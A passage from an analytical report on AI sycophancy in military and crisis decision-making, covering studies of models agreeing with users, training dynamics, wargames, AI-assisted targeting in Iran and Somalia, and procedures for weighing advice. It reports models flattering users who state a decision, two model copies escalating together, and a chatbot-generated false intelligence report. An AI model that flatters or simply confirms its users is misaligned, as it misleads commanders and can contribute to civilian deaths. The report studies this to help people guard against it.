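The two studies of wording seem to disagree about confident users. *Ask Don't Tell* found that models were more sycophantic towards people who expressed conviction, but the models in Parikh's study agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Part of the reason may be that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, which is easy to accept about either cat. The studies also used different measures. One graded answers of 150 to 200 words for flattery and similar behaviour, and the other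 counted how often models said yes. Both found that stating a preference plainly increases agreement.

Sycophancy has fallen in some respects. In *Ask Don't Tell*, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower on sycophancy than the older GPT-4o. The newest models no longer give in to the most obvious request for approval, but they still tend to agree with someone who reports a decision. None of this evidence involves a military question, and a forced yes or no leaves out the warnings that a longer answer might contain. In *Ask Don't Tell*, answers on medical topics were less sycophantic than answers about hobbies, so models may also be more careful about a military strike than about everyday matters.

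### Why training can reward agreement

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they like better. A separate program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores each answer. The developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the people comparing answers slightly favour those that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher.

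Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the chatbot. In a common mathematical model of this process, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer over a disagreeing one by:

e^(strength of training × difference in score)

If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time (a score difference of about 0.2) and the chatbot initially agrees half the time, training with a strength of 1 would make it agree 55% of the time, like the raters. A strength of 5 would raise this to 73%, and a strength of 10 to 88%. Dubois and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Shapira and colleagues that rests on a similar idea, that training amplifies sycophancy when answers endorsing the user's beliefs tend to score higher.

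People seem to like agreement. Cheng's participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In the donation experiment, people who thought their adviser agreed with them tended to find the adviser less manipulative, whether it was a person or a chatbot. An army that asked staff officers which chatbot they preferred could end up choosing the one that agreed with them most.

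Parikh found more direct evidence by testing several models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of "I've settled on" rose from 19 to 42 points during a stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The effect was there before that stage, so training on preferences cannot be its only cause. Models also learn from human writing and conversation, in which people often agree with each other.

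Developers can also train models against sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, and later added a training signal to reduce sycophancy. If the training examples mostly contained phrases like "right?", that might explain why newer models resist those phrases but not a plainly stated decision. Parikh's data fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because companies do not publish enough about how they train their models.

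### Warnings about military use

In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) examines the technical, organisational and operational sides of the problem in AI systems that help with targeting and planning. According to the Asser Institute, the Dutch research centre where Kwik works, he proposes to reduce the danger through better design and user training. The institute gives the example of DefGPT, a chatbot that the Dutch army is developing for its operators.

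It is useful to examine both the organisation and the software because each can hide a failure in the other. If a planner's chatbot endorses a weak plan, the planner's colleagues may notice the weakness. But if they have learned not to contradict the commander, they already have a reason to stay quiet, and the chatbot's endorsement gives them another.

China's military newspaper, PLA Daily, raised a similar concern on 9 June 2026. According to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, its article called the tendency a "severe threat" and warned that AI could validate choices people had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. The article attributed the tendency to training methods and human feedback, and named command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk. In Liu's account, it describes no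 case in which this has happened.

PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and Lim points out that it publishes nothing without institutional approval. Its warning that a machine may flatter a commander is therefore good evidence of a concern that the leadership allows it to express, but does not show what Chinese officers believe or how their systems behave. In about 57,000 of the newspaper's articles on AI, command or party control, Lim found none that connected the quality of the data that military AI depends on with the incentive the purges give subordinates to send false reports.

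According to Sputnik's Arabic service, relaying coverage in the South China Morning Post, the Chinese article proposed that military systems show their assumptions, the evidence against their conclusions and alternative scenarios, and that different models check one another's work. Cross-checking is only useful if the models differ, because two models that both lean towards the user's stated decision could both confirm it.

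### Roles and objectives in simulations

Crisis simulations show that instructions can change a model's choices even when nobody asks it to approve a plan. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams of players. The human and simulated teams made broadly similar choices but differed on particular actions. The models' choices depended partly on the strategic instructions they received and on whether they simulated a discussion before deciding.

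Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths had no significant effect on the decisions. One part of a prompt can therefore change a model's answer greatly while another that ought to matter makes little difference, and an officer cannot easily guess which words will affect the answer. The models in that study are several generations old, so its results are better evidence of the problem than of how current models would behave in the same crisis.

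Instructions can also make a model more cautious. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused the design of an earlier wargame in which models had tended to escalate, and added two simple interventions that needed no technical changes to the models. These substantially reduced escalation. The study argues that calls to restrict such models in national security are therefore premature. But if a few changes can make a model more restrained, a commander who wants to attack could probably find others that make it less restrained. Someone who saw only the model's recommendation would not know which kind of instructions had produced it.

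The clearest evidence that models do not always support a user's plan comes from a business scenario. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini advise a company's financial vice-president, who had put $10 million into one of the company's two divisions and, five years later, had another $20 million to invest. In 500 trials, the division had kept declining and he told the model he wanted to put more money into it. The model never supported him, whereas one that simply agreed with its user would have done so at least sometimes.

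This does not show that the model identified a bad plan, because it also backed only 28 of 500 proposals to put more money into a division that was recovering. Yet when the model made the investment itself, it gave a recovering division about $14 million of the $20 million. It may have favoured splitting the money, or responded to how the vice-president made his request. A military adviser that opposed nearly every proposal to continue would be little more useful than one that approved them all.

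The same model behaved very differently in other roles. As an investor, it gave about 23% of the new money to a failing division it had chosen earlier. As an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades and whose job, savings and reputation depended on it, the model gave the division 69% on average. The amounts and the wording of the prompts also differed, so the personal story may not account for the whole change. When two copies of the model discussed an investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. Having models check each other may therefore increase escalation if they have to agree on an answer.

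In the 69% case, the model was playing the person with the failing project, not advising him. An officer who writes that he has defended a plan for months and that his command depends on it gives a model similar information, but as an adviser the model might treat his stake in the plan as a reason for caution. None of these experiments tested that.

### Agreement, certainty and decisions

A model's agreement may not make a user more certain, and even if it does, he may not act differently. The evidence that models agree with users is the strongest. There is reasonably good evidence that this agreement makes users more certain, at least in personal disputes, but only weak evidence that it changes their decisions.

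The main evidence on certainty comes from two experiments by Cheng's team with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who used a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, according to Stanford (2026). It also made them less inclined to help others, according to the title of the team's paper. These are stated beliefs and intentions, which people do not always act on.

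The effect could be weaker for a military plan than for a quarrel with a friend, because an officer has colleagues who can challenge him and he may later learn whether he was right. It could also be stronger, because he may have staked his reputation on the plan and so have more reason to welcome support. Röthlingshöfer's diagnosis experiment, in which agreement from a computer voice raised people's confidence, suggests that the effect is not limited to personal quarrels.

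In the donation experiment, participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Those who received advice stated a provisional amount before the conversation and made a final choice after it.

| Source of advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| No advice | £30.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant, and the provisional amount strongly predicted the final one. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its results are compatible with the chatbot reducing donations by up to about £10 or having no effect.

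The researchers conclude that the model adapted its advice to the user's perspective. When they asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it suggested a specific amount to about two-thirds of participants, averaging £36.70. Human advisers who named an amount suggested an average of £35.90. An army that tested a model only with neutral questions could therefore be misled about the advice its officers would receive.

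If an adviser mostly affirms what people already intend, people's decisions should stay much the same. Unchanged donations therefore don't prove that sycophancy is harmless. Its main danger may be that people keep plans they would have dropped if the adviser had objected. The donation experiment could not detect this, because neither the chatbot nor the human advisers challenged people often enough for a comparison.

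AI advice can change decisions when it argues for something the user did not choose. In Rahman's stock-ranking experiment, the AI argued for a fixed ranking, and many participants changed theirs. The people choosing donations had a different task, but their adviser also adapted to their views instead of arguing for a fixed answer.

An experiment could measure the harm from agreement by having officers privately record a plan and how sure they are of it. Each officer would then consult a model that tends to support the plan, a model that gives the strongest case against it, or no model. New evidence would later show that half of the plans were bad. If sycophancy keeps people attached to bad plans, officers with the agreeable model would abandon them less often than officers who had no advice. If it only makes people feel better, the two groups would abandon bad plans equally often, but officers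 with the agreeable model would have been surer of their plans before the new evidence.

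## How much an AI recommendation should count in a crisis

Even an AI system that never flattered its users would change few decisions if most of them had already made up their minds. How often its recommendations change decisions depends on how many users are still open to them and how often the system contradicts those users, whereas how often they should depends on how well the system distinguishes good options from bad ones. Commanders can therefore ignore an excellent adviser or defer to one whose approval is almost no evidence that an option is good.

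### How often a recommendation changes a decision

A recommendation changes a decision only if it differs from what the person would otherwise have done and the person then switches. For each group of users, the share of all decisions that change is:

share of users in the group × chance that the AI disagrees × chance of switching when it does

The table applies this to an imaginary headquarters where 80% of the people who consult the system have already decided. The rest lean towards an option or have no view. For people with no view, "disagrees" means the AI recommends something they would not have chosen without it.

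| Users | Share of users | AI disagrees | Switch when it disagrees | Share of all decisions that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 80% | 40% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Not settled | 20% | 40% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Total | 100% | | | 4.8% |

Two-thirds of the changes come from the fifth of users who had not yet decided. If the system is sycophantic and disagrees only 10% of the time with users who had already decided, the total falls to 3.6%. The drop is modest because those users seldom switched anyway, but they now hear three-quarters fewer objections.

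The share of users who have already settled on an option matters more. If 50% of users had settled instead of 80%, and the AI disagreed with settled and unsettled users alike 40% of the time, 9% of decisions would change. Nobody has measured any of these values for commanders. In Röthlingshöfer's diagnosis experiment, people switched after 45.7% of disagreements, but they had no orders to reverse.

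### What agreement and dissent are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to work out how much a recommendation should count. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this advice if the option is best ÷ chance of this advice if it is not)

Suppose a commander is 70% confident that a northern route is best, or odds of 7 to 3. An adviser whose answer does not depend on the commander's opinion or sources endorses an option 90% of the time when it is best and 30% of the time when it is not. The adviser is three times as likely to endorse the northern route if it is best, so an endorsement raises the odds to 7 to 1 and the commander's confidence to 87.5%.

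An agreeable adviser endorses the best option 95% of the time and other options 85% of the time. It would probably have endorsed whichever route the commander favoured, so its endorsement raises his confidence only to about 72%.

| Adviser | Endorses the best option | Endorses other options | Confidence after it agrees | Confidence after it dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 25% |
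| Agreeable | 95% | 85% | 72% | 44% |

The agreeable adviser's objections deserve much more attention than its agreement. It objects to 15% of inferior options and only 5% of the best ones, so an objection is three times as likely when the option is inferior. It objects in only 8% of consultations, so a commander might consult it a dozen times before hearing one objection. An objection from the independent adviser is even stronger evidence that the option is inferior.

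An AI can agree more or less often depending on how the commander asks. Suppose that, when asked neutrally, it endorses the best option 70% of the time and other options 30% of the time. In Parikh's tests, telling a model "I've settled on" an option raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points. If that increase applied equally to the best option and the others, the rates would become 94% and 54%. For a commander who starts out 70% confident in a plan, agreement would then raise confidence to 80%, compared with 84% if the question had been neutral. Dissent would lower it to 23%, compared with 50% after a neutral question. An objection from a system that has been told the commander has decided is therefore especially worth investigating. But Parikh's questions had no right answers, so his results do not show whether the increase is the same for good and bad plans.

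Asking an agreeable adviser the same question repeatedly adds little evidence. Even if its answers in five separate conversations were independent, five endorsements would raise the commander's confidence only from 70% to about 80%. One endorsement from the independent adviser would raise it more. In practice the five answers would add even less, because they come from the same model and share its errors.

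If settled commanders choose the best option 70% of the time, the independent adviser will dissent in 28 of every 100 cases, and in 21 of those the commander will have chosen an inferior option. A commander who switches after only 5% of objections will change his mind once or twice in those 28 cases, so he will keep at least 19 of the 21 inferior choices.

### Tactical targeting

An army can best estimate an adviser's error rates in tactical targeting, where it handles many similar cases and can check some of them afterwards. The NDTV opinion column *How Anthropic's Claude AI Helped US Bomb Iran* repeats +972's finding that Lavender was wrong 10% of the time. It also quotes Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute as saying that about 3,600 people were "targeted by mistake". If the 10% means that one flagged person in ten was not a militant, an officer with no other information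 should be 90% confident that a flagged person is a militant.

Whether 90% is enough depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Acting is worthwhile when the officer's confidence exceeds:

harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of waiting wrongly)

If striking the wrong building is nine times as bad as letting a real target go, the officer needs to be more than 90% confident before striking. If she starts at 70%, even the independent adviser's endorsement would leave her just below that threshold.

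The balance is reversed for a ship's crew who think an aircraft is attacking them. If holding fire against a real attacker is four times as bad as firing at a harmless aircraft, they should fire whenever they put the probability of an attack above 20%. For a crew who start at 70%, the independent adviser's assessment of "not hostile" lowers that probability to 25%, which is still above the threshold. People can therefore overrule good advice without any bias against machines, because they fear one mistake more than the other. That does not excuse the crew of the *Vincennes*, who misreported what their own radar showed.

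When there is no time to check a warning, acting on it can still be sensible if a false alarm would do little harm. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who turns away from a missile battery that does not exist wastes some fuel, but a targeting officer who acts just as quickly on a mistaken recommendation may kill civilians.

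The Minab school strike shows how easily people can mistake repeated approval for independent evidence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports, citing Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Pentagon inquiry, that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders later reviewed the target, and confidence that it was military remained high throughout.

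Suppose each reviewer approves a genuine military site 95% of the time and a misidentified one 20% of the time. Three independent approvals would raise confidence that a site is genuine from 70% to 99.6%. If the second and third reviewers only reread the record the first had used, their approvals add no evidence, and confidence should rise only to about 92%. If the original 70% was also based on that record, confidence should stay at 70% after all three approvals.

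According to the same account, some personnel expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The absence of a warning would be reassuring only if Maven usually flagged such problems. Palantir says that finding flaws in the intelligence was not its responsibility. After the strike, it added tools for rechecking the intelligence. If Maven had no such check beforehand, the absence of a warning should not have made anyone more confident.

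Reviewers also had little time. After diplomatic talks collapsed, they had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Central Command's civilian-harm team could have given a more independent opinion, but staff cuts had reduced it from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that American doctrine includes an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, and that it is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab.

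### Theatre command

A theatre commander runs a whole campaign and must decide which targets to strike first, with which forces and for how long. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains that AI appeals to these commanders because they have to combine a lot of information quickly. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven identified the unit best placed to hit each target in that war and proposed directions of attack and munitions.

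A commander can check parts of an AI-recommended plan against experience. Logistics staff know how well the software predicts flight times, and records of past strikes show what a given bomb does to a bunker. Nobody knows how often the software is right to attack ports before airfields, because each campaign happens once and its outcome has many causes. The commander should therefore give the flight times considerable weight and the order of attack much less, even if the recommendation gives both the same confidence score.

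The commander should also avoid counting one system's output several times. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Guardian report that Palantir's system suggests targets, recommends weapons, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. If the system misidentifies a clinic as a command post, its weapon recommendation and legal assessment may both repeat the error.

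Much of the software's influence at this level comes from the number of targets it produces. A former senior military official told Defense One that commanders typically work through their prepared target lists in about two weeks and then demand more. A commander who asks for more targets has already decided to continue the campaign, and a longer list gives him no reason to reconsider.

### Faster target production and restraint

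Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that a commander could judge every target correctly and still cause more destruction than anyone had intended. The laws of war do not require an army to strike every lawful target. Armies hold back for moral and practical reasons, and because they cannot find or attack everything the law would allow. Software that finds lawful targets faster weakens this last limit, so an army can destroy far more without breaking the law.

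At the rates in Shereshevsky's illustration, people would find 100 targets a year and an AI system would find 18,250. A commander who rejected 30% of the targets in each case would approve 70 strikes a year without the AI and 12,775 with it. To keep the total at 70, he would have to reject 99.6% of the AI's targets. Ammunition and aircraft would limit the number of strikes, but a commander who is as selective as before can still approve far more of them.

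Palantir's Shyam Sankar describes a similar increase as an achievement. In an interview rebroadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he says that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For the war against Iran, he says, one person planned twice as many in two weeks. By his figures, each planner now produces targets at least 1,300 times as fast. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he did not say how much other people checked the targets afterwards.

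There is little direct evidence on restraint, and Shereshevsky says the argument rests on theory. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. His proposed remedies include presuming a strike illegal if AI helped plan it and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, and allowing AI-assisted strikes only on high-value targets. He acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

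Somalia allows a rough comparison of the two years before Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. The monitoring group Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the first period, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the second (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026). *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which uses these figures, reports no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

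Shortly before the software arrived, however, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The increase might therefore have happened without Maven, and the software may just have helped to carry out the new policy.

### A head of government's choice about force

No AI system has a track record of advising leaders on whether to go to war. Such decisions are rare, and nobody can see what the alternative would have led to, so any figures put into Bayes' rule would be guesses. A leader should therefore give little weight to an AI's bare verdict for or against using force. Its reasons may deserve more weight, because people can check them. If one reason is that an ally has closed its airfields to American bombers, an official can call the ally to check, and how often the AI agrees with its users no longer matters.

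Leaders often have time for such checks. Kennedy took six days to announce the blockade of Cuba, whereas an air-defence crew may have seconds.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024). The paper describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts discussed an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the human experts at the table. The AI became "just another voice", and Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that it could slow decisions down.

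In Iran, by contrast, AI reportedly sped up targeting. The difference may be that targeting staff were using a system their command had already adopted, while the experts were using an unfamiliar one during a crisis. A president who had used the same assistant for a year might ask fewer questions.

The workshop is weak evidence about how real leaders behave because it was a discussion, not a controlled experiment, and the experts had no plan of their own to defend. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that people who trust an AI too much could all converge on its view, particularly when time is short. One expert compared having an AI in the room to having Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, at the table.

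The experts were also unsure how to interpret an opponent's use of AI. The scenario included intelligence that China had removed humans from some of its decisions, and they could not tell whether a Chinese move came from a person or a machine. A machine's aggressive move might be deliberate or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. A leader's assumptions about the enemy's AI could therefore lead him to favour retaliation before he consults his own AI.

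Leaders can also ask an AI questions that are too narrow. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that targeting systems generate as many valuable military targets as possible but do not address whether more strikes will bring victory. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military success. An accurate list of 1,000 targets should barely affect a president's decision to go to war, but it may persuade him because it makes the war look easy to carry out.

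### AI output in a group argument

Advisers who would never change their own minds can still use an AI's answer to persuade others. A defence secretary who has long favoured a strike might tell an undecided president, "We ran this through the system, and it agrees." The AI's answer may then decide the president's view.

The president should ask how many times the secretary consulted an AI. Suppose the secretary asked three separate systems, each as good as the independent adviser above, and mentioned only one that agreed with him. At least one of the three would endorse his option 99.9% of the time if it were the best one, and about 66% of the time if it were inferior. A president who was initially 70% confident that the option was best, and thought the secretary had asked only once, would raise his confidence to 87.5%. If he knew about all three attempts but not the other two answers, he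 should raise it only to 78%.

The department that owns the AI may have an advantage in these arguments. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect AI systems to reflect their developers' assumptions, and they expect the best-funded departments to build the most capable systems. If the Pentagon has the best system, the State Department may have to argue against that system's output with much less evidence of its own.

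AI output can also help the less powerful side. A junior diplomat could use it to put forward an option that nobody senior had proposed. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest using AI to challenge preferred strategies and widen the range of options. Such a challenge is most useful if it reaches the leader before his colleagues have committed themselves. Once they have, they can dismiss the AI as unreliable when it disagrees with them and cite it when it agrees.

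### Facts, targets and options that arrive earlier

An AI can influence a decision before anyone asks it for a recommendation. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, argues that AI systems increasingly affect which information gets priority, which options seem most credible and how much time people have to think. A commander might read an AI summary on Monday, come to favour a strike because of it, and ask for a recommendation on Wednesday. If the AI then endorses the strike, its advice will appear to have had no effect because he already favoured that option.

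The calculation at the start of this section omits this earlier influence, which could change more decisions than the recommendations themselves. Suppose 80% of users have already settled on an option, a quarter of them formed that preference from AI output, and 30% of that quarter would have chosen differently without it. AI would then have changed 6% of all decisions before anyone asked for a recommendation, and 4.8% afterwards. The commander who read the summary on Monday may also count the same evidence twice, because his initial confidence already reflects the AI's work.

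*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the US military began making plans in response to a false intelligence report. The report, circulated in spring 2026, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) relays Lillis and Cohen's account that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest.

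The officers planning a response may never have consulted an AI. They received what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, so they may have had no reason to ask how accurate the chatbot was. If they had known where the claim came from, they could have checked it against the manifest.

### What the public record shows about the order of deciding and asking

No published account of an AI-assisted operation in 2025 or 2026 establishes what a commander or leader preferred before consulting the system, though a few describe part of the sequence of events.

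In the case of the Chinese ship, the analyst asked the chatbot before the military made its plans. The published accounts do not explain why he asked about that ship. He may have been routinely checking manifests, or he may already have suspected it was carrying something illicit.

In the case of the Minab strike, the US decided to attack Iran before it finalised the targets. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* relays Bloomberg's report that the decision to launch a large air campaign limited the time for finalising them. What happened with the school itself is less clear. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day.

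*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a different account, based on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They think the compound was probably on a target list people had compiled over decades, and say human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Both accounts could be true if analysts listed the site years ago and Maven later selected it for the opening attack. Neither account shows what the final reviewers thought of the site before they saw Maven's recommendation.

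Official descriptions of Claude's role are even less informative. The NDTV column cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during the strikes on Iran, but notes that nobody has disclosed what those phrases meant in practice. Simulating a battle could help a commander choose a plan or rehearse one he had already chosen.

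Two older cases show how incomplete the evidence can be even after an investigation. In the Barisha raid, Maven's detection came before the commander's order, but the results of a second Pentagon review remain unpublished, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A US official said that Maven had helped select targets for that night's 85 strikes, but Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that the military later could not say whether it had used AI in the strike that killed al-Rawi.

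The Pentagon's report on Minab may clarify when Maven recommended the school. But it won't show whether the recommendation changed anyone's mind unless investigators also asked the reviewers what they had believed about the site beforehand, and why.

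## Procedures that let advice change a decision

Several procedures might help people judge advice on its merits. The simplest is for an officer to write down what he thinks before he sees a recommendation. Some procedures help people reject an AI's wrong advice and others help them accept its correct advice, but a procedure that improves one can worsen the other.

| Procedure | Error it targets | Main cost |
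|---|---|---|
| Recording a view and a confidence level before seeing the advice | Deferring to a wrong machine | People may cling to the view they recorded |
| Combining separate human and machine judgements | Both deference and stubbornness | A second person's time |
| Having someone who does not know the commander's preference ask the question | Sycophancy and confirmation-seeking | Another person, and some lost context |
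| Asking for the case against the favoured option | Confirmation-seeking | Reading time and longer meetings |
| Listing options without ranking them | Automation bias | Users lose information about which option is best |
| Explaining the advice and showing its confidence | Algorithm aversion | Wrong advice may become more persuasive |
| Training | Automation bias | Staff time, and regular practice without the software |

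### Writing down a first view

Before the software shows its answer, the officer records which option he favours and how sure he is, or that he has no view. As the veterinary radiologists showed, this need not take extra time, but it can make people less likely to agree with an AI, even when the AI is right. Officers who deferred too readily may therefore become too reluctant to change their minds.

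*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets from experiments in which people judged things like skin lesions, news headlines and possible deepfakes. When the AI contradicted their first answer, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong.

In 100 typical cases, the AI's answer differed from the person's in about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those. At the rates above, people would correct seven mistakes and make about three new ones, a net gain of about four. Switching every time would have corrected 21 and made 13, a net gain of about eight. People who judged first and then revised therefore kept their own answers too often, at least with an AI this accurate.

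These figures include no comparison with people who had formed a view but not recorded it, so they do not prove that recording an answer made people stubborn. An officer can probably reduce the risk by keeping his entry private until he has decided, so that he has no public position to defend. Recording his confidence as a percentage may also help, because he can take the advice seriously by dropping from 80% to 55% without announcing that he was wrong.

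### Letting a second person settle disagreements

To get around this stubbornness, Berger and colleagues propose a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without AI advice.

The researchers simulated this procedure rather than having people follow it. They drew on more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, paired people who had judged the same case unaided, and calculated what each pair and the AI would have decided together. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

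| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Final answer correct if the AI was right | Final answer correct if the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first person saw the advice and decided | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decided independently | 71% | 47% |

The tree is worse at rejecting wrong answers, but it performs better overall because the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. If the rates in the table stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI was right in fewer than about 47% of disagreements, which could happen if an enemy began using decoys.

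It also needs competent people. If everyone's errors are independent, and both people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the tree's accuracy is:

h × a + h² × (1 − a) + h × (1 − h) × a

If the analysts are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree is right in about 83% of cases and requires the second analyst in 38%. If the analysts are right only 55% of the time, the tree's accuracy falls to 70%, well below the AI's 80% alone.

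In the real datasets, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. A targeting cell with 50 cases a day would need one for roughly 11 to 25 of them. The second person should be good at the task, because when that person came from the weakest third, people did slightly worse with the tree than with ordinary advice. A senior analyst who sees only the disputed cases would fit the role.

The tree is unusually well suited to people who have already decided, because it does not require anyone to change their mind. An officer who is sure that a building is a headquarters can go on believing it, but his opinion is only one of three votes. The tree suits repeated yes-or-no judgements, but a commander is unlikely to accept it for a decision to launch an offensive. None of the ten datasets was military.

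The decision tree misses errors that the analyst and the AI share, because it requires another opinion only when they disagree. If both rely on the same outdated database, they will probably both identify a school as a barracks.

Adding AI advisers is cheaper than adding human ones, but it helps only up to a point. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants with three AI advisers were more accurate than those with one, but having five did not help further. When the advisers were sharply divided, participants hesitated and became less accurate and less confident. A headquarters that consults several systems needs to decide beforehand what to do when they disagree.

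### Keeping the preference out of the question

A commander's wording can reveal the answer he hopes for, so a duty officer who does not know which option he prefers could write the question to the chatbot instead. She would have the intelligence reports and the options. This should remove one source of sycophancy, but the evidence comes from how models answer, so it is uncertain whether commanders would decide differently.

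The duty officer should work from the reports and avoid the commander's planning guidance, which usually reveals his preference. In a small staff this may not be enough, because people who have worked for someone for a year can often guess what he wants. The commander may also know something the duty officer does not, such as an allied unit's promise to hold a crossing. He should be able to add such facts to the question, but without his opinion of them.

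All this might take five minutes. A commander working alone can at least delete "I've decided" and name the alternatives, though he still chooses which facts to include.

### Asking for the case against

A neutral question may still produce a bland answer. In *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell of the US Army's staff college therefore propose an AI "Chief Skeptic". It would make leaders test rival explanations against each piece of evidence and replace phrases such as "it's likely" with a probability. They argue that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software would have forced officials to consider that Saddam Hussein might be bluffing about his weapons. They report no test of the idea, and officials determined to invade could have ignored it.

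*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hearing both sides corrects people's first views. The 507 participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and rated their confidence. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

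This does not show that a single adviser is useless. The lone AI defended the false statement as often as the true one, so if it was equally persuasive either way, its helpful and harmful effects would cancel out. The people who read the debate also started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may have come from guessing again. Still, an officer who favours a plan would be unwise to hear only its advocate. The debate takes about three minutes to read, with each side making three arguments of up to 100 words.

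Discussing the debate afterwards did not make groups more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Majority votes by people who read the debate without discussing it were right 62.5% of the time. A commander short of time could have his staff read both sides and vote privately, without a group discussion.

### Human and machine devil's advocates

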